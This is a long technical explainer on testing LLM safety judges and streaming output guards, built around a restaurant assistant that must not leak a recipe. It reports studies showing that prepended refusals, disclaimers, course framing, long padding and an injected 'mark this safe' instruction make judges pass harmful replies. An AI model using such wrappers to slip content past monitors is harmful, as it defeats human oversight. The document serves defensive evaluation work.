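The effect of a missing caveat depends on how the check uses caveats. Some gates, like RA-LLM, block any reply that contains a refusal phrase. An evaluation script may use the same phrases for the opposite purpose and count any reply containing one as safe. A content check should ignore these phrases and look for harmful instructions.

| Reply | Gate that blocks refusal phrases | Script that counts refusal phrases as safe | Accurate check on content |
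|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene tip, then the recipe | Passes it (wrong) | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Apology, then the recipe | Blocks it | Safe (wrong) | Unsafe |
| Hygiene tips only | Passes them | Unsafe (wrong) | Safe |
| Apology only | Blocks it | Safe | Safe |

A jailbreak that removes caveats gets the recipe past the gate, but the script still classifies the reply correctly. When an apology comes before the recipe, the gate blocks the reply but the script misclassifies it. If the restaurant used the script to evaluate its gate, the two would disagree about every reply in the table.

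The effect of a missing caveat is harder to predict when a judge has learned its own cues. Most of the judges Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested rated a reply as safer when it included an apology, so leaving the apology out should make those judges stricter. With Command R as the judge, leaving it out should help the attacker. The restaurant therefore can't assume that a missing caveat makes its own check more lenient.

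Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard against a baseline list of refusal phrases, which they compiled from real refusals. Such lists can misclassify full answers as refusals. One entry is a complete sentence reminding the user to use the information responsibly, which could just as well follow a full answer. Another is "September 2021", presumably because older models gave that date when explaining the limits of their knowledge. A reply that gives the recipe and mentions that the soup joined the menu in September 2021 would count as a refusal.

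On a test of refusal detection, the list scored 71.0 out of 100 on F1, and GPT-4 scored 98.1. F1 combines the share of detected refusals that are real with the share of real refusals that the method detects.

Rao and colleagues wrote a rule for their human annotators that classifies a reply by what it does. A reply counts as a refusal if it declines outright, steers the conversation elsewhere, or answers some parts of a request and declines others. A reply that refuses and then complies is not a refusal, so an apology followed by the soup recipe counts as compliance. An answer with warnings or disclaimers is not a refusal either, nor is one hidden inside a story.

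The rule doesn't settle whether a reply is harmful. If a customer asks for the recipe and the supplier's prices, and the assistant gives the recipe but withholds the prices, the rule counts the reply as a refusal even though the assistant has disclosed the recipe. Rao and colleagues had their annotators judge harm separately. Agreement was 0.72 for refusal but only 0.50 for harm, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The higher agreement may be part of the appeal of counting refusals.

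### Harmful text that comes late

An opening also moves the recipe further into the reply and adds to the harmless text around it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested whether position and surrounding text affect detection. They built lists of numbered sentences from collections of online posts and asked three small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, to identify the harmful ones by number.

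To test position, they used 1,500-token inputs that were one-quarter harmful and placed the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third. They repeated each setting 128 times with different sentences. The models generally detected harm best when it came first and worst when it came last, though Mistral did slightly better with the middle third than the first on two of the three datasets.

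The researchers also added harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed. As the lists grew, the models missed more of the harmful sentences and flagged more harmless ones. A larger window could therefore make some recipes harder to detect if the extra text is mostly harmless.

This evidence applies only indirectly to output checks. The inputs were lists of unrelated sentences, which don't flow like a real reply. The task was also harder than an output check's, since a check can block a reply after recognising only part of the recipe. Moving the harmful text from one third of the input to the next shifts it by about 500 tokens, whereas adding a sentence about washing your hands shifts it by perhaps 20. If one such sentence changes a verdict, the shift in position is probably too small to be the reason, and the wording is a more likely cause.

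### When the opening should count

Some opening sentences should change the verdict. "This is the recipe for the supermarket's soup, not ours" makes the text that follows harmless if it's true, and a check that ignored it might block a good reply. If the sentence is false and the house recipe follows, the check should block the reply, but it may need a copy of the house recipe to detect this. An opening hygiene tip should make no difference, because it doesn't indicate which recipe follows.

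The table shows how this applies to the restaurant. The request is the same in every row, and the reply contains the house recipe except where noted.

| Condition | Can the opening change the verdict? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|
| The check reads only the opening | Yes, since it reads nothing else | No |
| The opening pushes the recipe past the end of the window | Yes | No |
| A gate blocks refusal phrases | Yes, a reply without them passes | No |
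| A script counts refusal phrases as safe | Yes, an apology makes the leak count as safe | No |
| A guard model reads the whole reply | Possibly, in either direction | No, if the opening is only a hygiene tip or an apology |
| A word list searches the whole reply for the secret ingredient | No, unless the opening itself contains a listed word | No |
| The opening falsely says the recipe is someone else's | Possibly | No |
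| The opening truthfully says the recipe is someone else's, and the house recipe doesn't appear | Possibly | Yes |
| The opening itself gives away part of the recipe | Yes | Yes |

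## Testing whether an added sentence changes the verdict

To test whether a hygiene tip affects its check, the restaurant can submit the same leaked recipe twice, once as the assistant wrote it and once with the tip in front. Only the tip differs, so a change of verdict must come from the tip or from randomness in the check. The tip is an example of a wrapper, which is fixed text that a tester adds to an unchanged reply. A change of verdict is called a flip.

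### The paired test

*Style Over Substance* develops this comparison into a full procedure for testing judges. The restaurant can use much the same steps to test its output check.

1. Collect replies that people have labelled by content. Some should reveal the recipe and some should not.
2. Write wrappers that leave the right verdict unchanged, such as a hygiene tip or an apology. Include a neutral sentence, such as the restaurant's opening hours, as a control.
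3. Add the wrappers with a program, and confirm that every character of the original reply is still there.
4. Have the check judge both forms with the same settings, and log the text it receives.
5. Count the flips among the replies that the check judged correctly in their original form.
6. Have the check judge the original replies again several times, to see how often its verdict changes without a wrapper.
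7. Test whether the changes go mainly in one direction, and correct for the number of wrappers.
8. Have people examine a sample of the flipped replies.

Fixed wrappers leave the recipe intact, whereas asking a language model to rewrite each reply in a different tone might lose an ingredient. But wrappers make the reply longer, which is why the log in step 4 matters. If a wrapper pushes the recipe past the end of the window, the flipped verdict is a coverage failure.

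The flip rate is

flip rate = (replies judged correctly without the wrapper and wrongly with it) / (replies judged correctly without it).

Suppose the restaurant tests 200 replies that all reveal the recipe.

| | Flagged with the tip | Passed with the tip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged without the tip | 153 | 27 | 180 |
| Passed without the tip | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The flip rate is 27/180, or 15%. The false negative rate rises from 10% to 22% because the tip causes 27 new misses and corrects 3 old ones. The restaurant needs both figures. If the tip had caused 20 new misses and corrected all 20 old ones, the false negative rate would have stayed at 10%, even though 40 verdicts had changed.

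A check that flags every reply never changes its verdict when a sentence is added. A low flip rate therefore means little unless the check is also tested on safe replies, for example with a test built from matched pairs.

### The noise floor

Language models can give different verdicts on identical input, even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant trace this partly to the servers, which process requests in batches and may run slightly different code depending on the traffic. This causes tiny numerical differences that can change a close verdict. When the researchers repeated their comparisons at temperature 0, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, and Mistral's 8x7B model changed none.

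Newer models aren't necessarily steadier. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether a judge's verdict changes when the safety policy in its instructions is reworded but keeps the same meaning. Noise was 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 6.3% for the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. After subtracting this noise, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to wording than GPT-5.4-mini (3.6% versus 1.1%), even though GPT-5.4-mini changed more of its verdicts overall (about 7.9% versus 4.3%).

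The noise floor depends on how the tester counts disagreements. *Style Over Substance* has each judge score the original reply three times and counts the reply as unstable unless all three verdicts agree. Weng and colleagues also use three runs, but they count the pairs of verdicts that differ. If a check returns "unsafe", "unsafe" and "safe", the first method counts the whole reply as unstable, while the second counts two of the three pairs. A noise floor of 6% by the first method is therefore 4% by the second. Because a flip is a difference between two verdicts, the pairwise figure is the closer comparison, though the first is more cautious.

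Three runs seem to be enough for most purposes. When Weng and colleagues doubled the number to six, their noise estimates changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

### Direction, chance and human review

A wrapper can change verdicts in both directions, as in the restaurant's table. The exact McNemar test measures whether one direction dominates, using only the replies whose verdict changed. If the wrapper had no tendency either way, each change would be like a coin toss. With *b* changes in one direction and *c* in the other, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

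p = 2 × Σᵢ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c),

where *i* runs from 0 to the smaller of *b* and *c*, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. If the result is above 1, p is 1. For the restaurant's 27 and 3, p is about 0.000008, so chance is a very poor explanation. For 5 and 0, p is 0.0625, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05 even though every change went the same way.

Testing more wrappers raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to about 37% for nine independent tests at the 0.05 threshold. The Holm correction sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by nine, the next by eight and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. With this correction, if all the verdict changes for the wrapper with the smallest p-value are in one direction, there must be at least nine of them for the result to be significant.

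*Style Over Substance* also gives each flip rate a confidence interval. The researchers drew replies at random from their set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the flip rate. They did this 5,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. They treated a flip rate as a real effect only if the whole interval was above the noise floor.

People still need to check some of the replies, because a flip is an error only if the label is right and the wrapper hasn't changed the correct verdict. Review matters even more when a model writes the test material. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that generates altered replies and lets a person accept, edit or reject each one before the judge scores it. In one test, a model edited 16 records of an AI agent's actions so that the actions would break a rule, and the reviewer had to correct 14 of them.

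The tool can also repeat identical inputs and change only the layout of a reply. Dev and colleagues used ten replies per test on three of their four benchmarks, too few for a restaurant to rely on the result. A judge that fails a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten.

### Results for nine wrappers

*Style Over Substance* applied this procedure to 600 replies from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak attempts and the replies they produced. Half were harmful and half were refusals. They came from four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 7B) and covered ten categories of harm.

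The researchers wrote six wrappers to make harmful replies sound safe and three to make refusals sound dangerous. Five add only commentary, such as a disclaimer, a reflection on ethics or a moralising ending. The other four add a claim that someone could dispute, such as an opening refusal that the rest of the reply contradicts, or a statement that the material is for a university course. All 2,700 wrapped replies contained the original text byte for byte.

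Eight judges scored the replies, and the experiment cost less than $10. One judge was a list of refusal phrases. It should pass any harmful reply that opens with a refusal, yet the paper reports no flips for that case. The published figures don't fit the rule in the paper's appendix, so this section omits them. The other seven judges use language models, and two of them are the same model with different grading prompts.

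| Judge | Noise floor | Opening refusal | Course framing | Highest of four commentary wrappers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% | 3.6% |
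| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

These are flip rates on the harmful replies. The researchers estimated the noise floor for Llama Guard 4 from repeated runs on wrapped replies because the service they used didn't allow repeated runs on the originals.

With the general prompt, GPT-4o-mini correctly flagged 291 of the 300 harmful replies. Adding a refusal to the start of the replies changed 58 of those verdicts to "safe", with a confidence interval of 15.0% to 24.0%, and corrected two of the nine earlier misses, so the false negative rate rose from 3% to about 22%. The same refusal had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5.

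Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, had a different weakness. The course framing flipped its verdict on 34 of the 277 harmful replies it had correctly flagged. The flip rates for OpenAI's guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, stayed within its noise on every wrapper. DeepSeek-Chat's flip rates were below its noise floor too, but only because that floor was so high, so the test can't show whether the wrappers affected it.

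The ethical reflection shows why the tests for noise and direction can disagree. On GPT-4o-mini, it flipped 14 correct verdicts, while repeated runs on the same originals produced no disagreements, so the wrapper clearly had some effect. But it also corrected five misses, and a split of 14 against 5 gives a p-value of 0.064 even before the Holm correction, so the direction remains uncertain. On Llama Guard 4, the split was 10 against 1, which gives a p-value of 0.012. Because this was the fourth smallest of the nine p-values, the Holm correction multiplies it by six, to 0.070, which is also too high to establish a direction.

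Some wrappers made judges stricter. When the researchers added a disclaimer, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught ten harmful replies it had missed before, and no verdict changed the other way. A moralising close had a similar effect on Llama Guard 4, which caught 16 of the 23 harmful replies it had missed.

Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged ten harmful replies when they included a disclaimer but passed them without one, so a jailbreak that suppresses caveats can help an attacker get past that judge. When GPT-4o-mini is the judge and uses the general prompt, an opening refusal helps the attacker instead.

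The number of flips varied by subject. With the opening refusal, GPT-4o-mini flipped 13 of 28 correct verdicts on disinformation but none of 17 on malware. The researchers suggest that added framing blends into prose more easily than into code. The numbers per subject are small, but the difference is a good reason for the restaurant to test recipes in running text as well as lists of ingredients.

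On the refusals, no wrapper flipped more than 2.3% of correct verdicts for any of the seven judges.

The researchers also used the judges to rank the four models by safety. Different judges ranked different models first, even without wrappers. The models' scores were so close that, for six of the seven judges, the top model stayed the same in only 39% to 85% of random resamples. The wrappers changed some rankings, but the researchers couldn't distinguish those changes from chance.

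### How far these results reach

Two people reviewed a sample that included 100 flips and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. That figure is weak evidence about the language models, because 51 of the 100 flips came from the list of refusal phrases. All ten unconfirmed flips involved supposed refusals that contained usable harmful content. The reviewers confirmed all 44 flips in which a harmful reply passed as safe.

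The review was only partly independent. An author of the paper labelled all 145 items in the sample, and a student from the same laboratory, who didn't know the hypothesis, labelled 40 of them. Their labels for harm agreed closely, at 0.949 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The replies came from old models, and a length limit cut off about 60% of them mid-sentence. Apart from the two guard models, the judges were small or mid-range models. GPT-4o-mini's 19.9% therefore doesn't predict the rate for a current leading model.

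The two wrappers with the largest effects also combined several elements, so the experiment can't show which element changed the verdicts. The opening refusal, for instance, came with a remark that the rest was hypothetical. The researchers also didn't vary the length or position of a wrapper.

### The effect of the grading prompt

GPT-4o-mini appears twice in the table because the researchers gave it two grading prompts. The general prompt told the judge to grade content and ignore tone, and warned that a reply which refuses and then gives harmful detail is unsafe. An opening refusal still flipped 19.9% of correct verdicts. The other, shorter prompt told the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to grade only whether the reply contained specific, convincing harmful content that someone could act on. With this prompt, the flip rate fell to 1.7%.

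The model and the replies were the same, so the prompt must account for most of the difference. It is less clear why the shorter prompt worked, because the two prompts differed in both length and wording, and the researchers tried only one of each kind. They also compared the prompts on only one model. Llama Guard 4 ran in its own fixed format without a grading prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether instructions could correct its weakness.

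For the restaurant, a content-only prompt would define a leak by the recipe's ingredients, quantities and steps, and tell the checker to judge only whether the reply contains them. The restaurant should rerun the paired test after any change to the prompt, since small changes can have large effects.

Weng and colleagues tested whether rewording a policy changes the verdicts of judges that assess the actions of AI agents. Three people had to agree that each reworded policy meant the same as the original. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy still changed 6.4% to 9.1% of verdicts above the noise floor for three of the four small judges. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no change beyond its noise. The judges also responded to changes in meaning, since a deliberately more lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe".

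Among the small judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording under the first policy but the most affected under the second. A vendor's result for its own policy therefore can't replace a test with the restaurant's policy.

### Changing the style or adding more text

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested larger changes to the reply. It used 100 replies from JailbreakBench, 50 unsafe and 50 safe, and three people labelled each one. The judges were four openly available models built to detect harm: WildGuard, ShieldGemma 9B, Llama Guard 3 8B and the classifier from HarmBench, a collection of tests for harmful behaviour.

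In one experiment, a language model rewrote each reply as a bulleted list, a news report or a story. A person then labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels, and the two sets of labels matched in at least 99% of cases. In the other experiment, the researchers kept the replies intact and added either a long refusal after each one or refusals both before and after it.

The table shows the false negative rates.

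| Judge | Original | Story | Long refusal after | Refusals before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Bulleted lists changed these rates by at most two percentage points, or one reply out of 50. The story format changed them much more for three judges. People still labeled the stories harmful, but a story may contain less precise detail than the original, so the rewriting may have made some cases harder to judge as well as changing their style.

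WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original replies, at 93%. With a long refusal added to the end of each reply, it passed all 100, including the harmful ones. Its false positive rate fell from 12% to zero, which would look like an improvement to anyone who tested only safe replies.

Adding more text can have a greater effect. The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose from 12% to 94% as the text added after the reply grew to at least 8,000 characters. Text this long can also push the input past a check's context window.

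Eiras and colleagues also added an instruction telling the judge to mark the reply as safe. The instruction barely affected the four specialised judges, but Selene Mini, a general-purpose judge with 8 billion parameters, misjudged 90% of the unsafe replies and 90% of the safe ones. If Selene Mini had only been following the instruction, it would have marked the safe replies correctly, so the added text seems to have disrupted its judging in some other way.

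Eiras and colleagues ran each test once at temperature 0 and did not measure a noise floor or test for significance. They reported changes in error rates rather than counts of flips, but we can calculate a minimum for some flip rates from their figures. Llama Guard 3 missed 2 of the 50 unsafe replies originally and 14 when a refusal was added before and after each reply, so at least 12 of its 48 correct verdicts (25%) flipped.

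*Style Over Substance* used six times as many replies, and its wrappers were short, so it is the better guide to what a single added sentence can do. *Know Thy Judge* shows that longer additions can defeat even an accurate judge. The studies had no judge in common and tested different versions of Llama Guard, so they can't show whether guard models improved in between. In both, the same addition could make one judge more lenient and another stricter.

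### Position and neutral controls

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested how the position of an added refusal sentence affects nine guard models. They inserted the sentence at the beginning, middle or end of harmful replies, without splitting any existing sentence. They tried three refusal sentences and counted a failure if at least one changed a correct verdict to "safe".

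The table gives the failure rates for four of the guards on two test sets, WildGuardTest with 282 harmful replies and Aegis2 with 394.

| Guard model | WildGuardTest: beginning / middle / end | Aegis2: beginning / middle / end |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 37.7% / 18.9% / 19.6% | 54.8% / 56.4% / 59.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% / 8.5% / 23.8% | 8.1% / 14.7% / 39.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% / 2.8% / 10.6% | 12.2% / 11.7% / 23.9% |
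| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% / 2.1% / 3.6% | 4.1% / 2.8% / 4.3% |

Feng and colleagues divide by all the harmful replies, including those the guard had already missed, so these figures are lower than the flip rates. WildGuard flagged only 67.4% of the harmful replies in WildGuardTest before any insertion, so a failure rate of 37.7% means that it changed about 56% of its correct verdicts. One of the three sentences, an apology joined to a refusal, produced that failure rate by itself.

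For both versions of Llama Guard 3, a refusal at the end of a reply caused more failures than one at the beginning. A restaurant that tests refusals only at the beginning could miss the worst case. The failure rate also depended on the wording. On WildGuard, it was 4.6% when the reply began with a two-word fragment of a refusal and 21.4% when it began with the complete sentence.

A guard may pass a harmful reply even when it classifies the reply as complying with the request. Qwen3Guard 8B judges whether a reply is harmful and also labels whether it is a refusal. When an inserted refusal flipped its verdict from harmful to safe, the refusal label changed in only 18.6% of cases.

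Feng and colleagues suggest that guards learn this shortcut from their training data. In WildGuard's data, 10,651 replies to harmful requests are labelled "refusal", and none of them is also labelled harmful. This is partly because the labelling rule counts a reply that refuses and then gives the harmful content as compliance. The labels therefore don't show how many harmful replies in the data contained refusal phrases.

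As a control, the researchers tried three neutral or non-refusing sentences at the beginning of the replies, including a fact about geography. At least one of them changed WildGuard's correct verdict on 0.7% of the harmful replies, so WildGuard's failures came mostly from the refusal wording. For one of Nvidia's guards, the rate was 5.3% with the controls and 5.6% with the refusals, so the refusal wording made little difference.

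The control sentences are also the closest published evidence on an irrelevant opening such as a hygiene tip. Feng and colleagues report control rates of 0.7% to 5.7% across five guards. Without a noise floor, some of that could be random variation. Unlike a fact about geography, a hygiene tip fits naturally before a recipe, so the restaurant has to test its own openings.

### Why repeating the same check doesn't help

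If a check's verdict can vary from run to run, it seems reasonable to run it three times and take the majority. Suppose the check passes a particular wrapped reply with probability *q* on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability that the majority passes it is

3q² − 2q³.

If each vote is independently wrong with probability q, a majority of three votes is wrong 2.8% of the time at q = 0.1, so voting removes most of the occasional errors. At q = 0.5 the majority is wrong 50% of the time, so voting makes no difference. At q = 0.95 it is wrong 99.3% of the time, so voting makes a frequent error slightly more likely.

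*Style Over Substance* ran the judge three times on each reply for its largest effects. For GPT-4o-mini with an opening refusal, taking the majority verdict lowered the flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%, and 14.4% of the replies flipped on all three runs. The refusal also made the judge less consistent. Its three verdicts disagreed for 10% of the replies with the refusal, compared with 0.5% of the originals. Llama Guard 4's verdicts barely changed between runs. With the course framing, 12.3% of the replies flipped in a single run and 11.9% flipped on all three.

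The number of runs that agree can help diagnose why a reply passes. A reply that passes once in three runs is probably close to the check's threshold, while one that passes every time points to a systematic error. Fixing that error requires changing the check, such as by improving the grading prompt or retraining for consistent verdicts.

Other research on judges has found the same limit. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) recommends repeated votes only for random variation. It found that rewriting a prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict 25% of the time, so voting does not always remove the effect of wording. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) looked at 23 comparisons between AI systems in which human votes had settled on a winner. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to reproduce the human result in 8 of them at any number of verdicts tested, GPT-6 Luna in 16, and Claude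 Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in only one.

A majority vote among several judges can do better than a single judge if their errors differ. If three judges each pass 20% of wrapped leaks and their errors are independent, the majority passes 10.4%. If they all pass the same replies, the majority still passes 20%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures both the correlation between judges' errors and the gain from using a panel. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose three judges partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. Their panel was much less sensitive to added text than most single judges, but an opening apology still affected its verdicts.

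## Testing whether the check reacts to the harm or to the request

A check that receives both the request and the reply can score well without using the reply. Suppose the restaurant tests its check on 1,000 replies. Half respond to requests for the soup recipe, with 450 giving the recipe and 50 refusing. The other half answer ordinary questions about bookings and allergens, and all are safe. A check that flags every reply to a recipe request catches all 450 leaks and wrongly flags only the 50 refusals. Its F1 is 94.7 out of 100, and its false positive rate is 9.1%.

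That check would also pass a wrapper test, because adding a hygiene tip to the reply doesn't change the request. But if a customer asks why the soup tastes so good and the assistant answers with the recipe, the check lets the recipe through.

Training data can teach a guard model to rely on the request instead of the reply. Almost all the unsafe replies in Lenin and colleagues' first training set were harmful from the first token. A streaming guard must classify the reply at every token, including the first, when it has little input besides the request. If the correct label at that point is nearly always the label of the whole reply, training rewards the guard for predicting the label from the request. If harm often started later, the correct label at the first token would be "safe" for those replies, and training would no longer reward this shortcut.

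### One request, two replies

Lenin and colleagues built 332 matched pairs to test HaloGuard 2.0. Each pair has one request and two replies, one safe and one that turns harmful partway through. The guard gets a pair right only if it flags the harmful reply and passes the safe one. A guard that used only the request would treat both replies alike and get every pair wrong.

These are the results for the guard after its first phase of training, with the counts worked out from the percentages.

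| Replies flagged | Share of pairs | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unsafe reply (correct) | 13.9% | 46 |
| Both | 45.8% | 152 |
| Neither | 40.4% | 134 |
| Only the safe reply | 0% | 0 |

A tester who looked only at the unsafe replies would count 46 + 152 = 198 catches out of 332, or 59.6%. That result is mediocre, but the tester would miss the real problem, which is that in 152 of those 198 cases the guard also flagged the safe reply to the same request.

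Lenin and colleagues take the zero in the last row as a sign that the guard was judging the request, since a guard that judged the replies would sometimes flag only the safe reply. The zero isn't enough by itself, because a perfect guard would never do this either. It is stronger evidence when combined with the 286 pairs in which both replies got the same verdict. If the two verdicts had been independent, the guard would have flagged only the safe reply in about 61 pairs. Something the two replies shared must have driven most of the verdicts. The request is the obvious candidate, but the replies also shared a topic and much of their vocabulary.

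The timing of the alarms also suggests that the guard reacts to the request. On the unsafe replies, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harmful text began, so at least half of the alarms can't have been a reaction to that text. In some of the 46 pairs counted as correct, the guard may also have raised an early alarm on the unsafe reply and happened not to raise one on the safe reply. In a later version of the guard, 37.4% of the false alarms on public benchmarks came within the first three tokens. The average score at the first token was 0.59 for safe replies that the guard flagged and 0.24 for those it passed.

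The guard's verdicts did depend partly on the reply. On HarmBench, where every request is harmful and half of the 400 replies are safe, it flagged none of the safe ones and had an F1 score of 91.6. But testing on HarmBench alone would have been misleading, because the guard's F1 was only 68.0 on XSTest-Response and 58.9 on WildGuardTest. Both consist mostly of safe replies, many of them to requests that sound harmful.

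The matched pairs are a weaker test of later versions of the guard, because the same process produced both the pairs and the data for the second phase of training. A guard trained on that data could do well partly because it recognises the style, an advantage the first-phase guard did not have. The pairs share no requests with the training data, and Lenin and colleagues fixed the set before they generated the second-phase data.

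### When the alarm comes

Let *o* be the onset and *a* the number of tokens the check has read when it first flags the reply. If *a* ≤ *o*, the alarm is early. Otherwise, the delay is *a* − *o*, the amount of harmful text the check needed before flagging the reply.

The restaurant might see these four cases.

| Reply | Onset | First alarm | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe straight away | 0 | 12 | Delay of 12 tokens |
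| Recipe after hygiene advice | 80 | 92 | Delay of 12 tokens |
| Recipe after hygiene advice | 80 | 12 | Early by 68 tokens |
| Recipe after hygiene advice | 80 | None | Missed |

The first three cases look equally good when measured by false negative rate. The first and third also look the same in a log that records only where each reply stopped, because both stopped at token 12.

The number of harmful tokens the customer has already seen is a separate measure from the delay, and the two are equal only if the screen keeps pace with the check. If the screen is 8 tokens ahead of the check, a delay of 12 means 20 tokens of the recipe have appeared. If the whole reply is held back until it has been checked, the check may need hundreds of tokens to flag the harm, but the customer sees none of it.

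People can disagree about whether an early alarm is a mistake. If the reply was going to reveal the recipe, stopping it early did no harm, and some guards are designed to predict whether a reply will become harmful. But early alarms can also stop safe replies that begin the same way. The restaurant can measure how often this happens by giving both replies in a pair the same opening, word for word. The check then receives the same input until the opening ends, so apart from random variation, an alarm during the opening of the unsafe reply is also a false alarm on the safe one.

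Streaming guards with similar detection rates can have very different delays. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares these guards on 813 unsafe replies, with each guard's threshold set to allow a fixed rate of false alarms.

| Guard | Detected, 5% false alarms | Median delay, 5% false alarms | Median delay, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 17 tokens |
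| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 12 tokens |

ToRA, the paper's own guard, was trained on labels that mark where the harm begins. A trial version without those labels detected slightly more replies, 85.0%, but its median delay was 25 tokens instead of 5. The trial used a single training run, so the difference in detection means little. The difference in delay is harder to dismiss, and it could let a reply leak most of a list of ingredients instead of just one.

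Delays are also hard to compare. A missed reply has no delay, so missing the replies it would have caught late lowers a guard's median. SingProbe matches Qwen3Guard-Stream's median delay of 7 tokens at the 5% setting but catches far fewer replies. Qwen3Guard-Stream also waits for two unsafe tokens in a row, while ToRA reacts to one.

The marked onset of harm may be imprecise. *Predict, Don't React* points out that the labels in this set of 813 replies mark the harmful sentence, not the exact token, and that such sentences typically begin with neutral words. An alarm on those neutral words would be counted as slightly late even though it came before the harmful content.

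Some measures ignore where the harm starts in a reply. *SentGuard* reports that its guard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences, with false alarms on 7.41% of safe replies. That is fast if the harm starts in the first sentence. But if it starts in the fifth, the guard flagged those replies before they contained any harm, and a guard that flagged them only once the harm appeared would get a worse score.

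### Where the harmful text begins

How much late onsets matter in practice depends on how common they are, and published figures seem to conflict. In the first corpus of Lenin and colleagues, only 2.2% of unsafe replies had any safe text before the harm. By contrast, *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a streaming guard of that name, reports that the first harmful word was among the first ten words in only 1.25% of replies.

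Part of the gap may come from what the researchers counted. Lenin and colleagues had a model quote the first passage that made a reply unsafe, and took the start of the quotation as the onset. Li and colleagues had a model pick out a single word. Suppose the secret of the soup is celeriac, and the assistant writes:

"To make the soup at home, you'll first need to roast 300 grams of celeriac."

If the model quotes the whole sentence, the onset is at 0 and the reply counts as harmful from the start. If the quotation begins at "roast", ten words come before it. If the harm is taken to begin at the secret ingredient, fourteen words come before it. Depending on the definition, the same reply could be among the 97.8% that are harmful from their first token, or its harm could begin after the first ten words.

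A neutral clause can move the onset of harm by ten or twenty words, but not by a hundred. Li and colleagues sorted the onset positions into ranges that went past 1,000 words and concluded that harm typically follows a harmless stretch, so the choice of replies probably affects the onset too. Lenin and colleagues got their harmful answers from models with reduced safety training, which tend to start answering at once. The benchmark in the Kelp paper uses ordinary chat models, such as Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which may put a disclaimer first when they go along with a harmful request.

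Li and colleagues show one reply of this kind. It opens by calling the exercise hypothetical and defensive, and Kelp's risk score stays between 0.24 and 0.48. The score climbs as the reply starts to outline an experiment and passes 0.9 when it reaches concrete technical steps. But the paper doesn't specify which replies went into the 1.25% figure, so the difference in models is a likely explanation, not an established one.

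The labelling could also have affected the figures. When two judges disagreed about a reply, Lenin and colleagues recorded no onset for it. Replies that drift gradually into harm seem the most likely to cause disagreement, so leaving them out may make late onsets look rarer than they are. Li and colleagues found 97% agreement between their labelling model and people on whether a whole reply was harmful, but this comparison didn't cover where the harm began.

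Nobody appears to have applied both definitions to the same replies. The restaurant could do this for 100 of its own leaks by marking the start of the first revealing sentence and the first revealing word in each. Its assistant is presumably an ordinary chat model, so the Kelp figure is the more relevant of the two. A jailbreak that demands a harmless opening would delay the onset further.

Training can build these assumptions into a guard. Li and colleagues use their finding to justify training Kelp to treat the first ten tokens of every reply as harmless. That is reasonable for long answers, but if the restaurant's assistant replies "The secret is celeriac", the whole leak fits within those ten tokens.

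Public test sets probably resemble the HaloGuard corpus more than the Kelp one. According to *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, most unsafe replies in existing safety datasets turn harmful near the start, so a guard can look effective on them by reacting to the request or to the reply's early words.

### How to read an early stop

The streaming content monitor (SCM) in *From Judgment to Interference* needed only the first 18% of a reply on average. Its largest version scored 97.45 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless replies. SCM stopped about half of the harmful replies within the first 10% of their tokens, and more than 80% within the first 30%.

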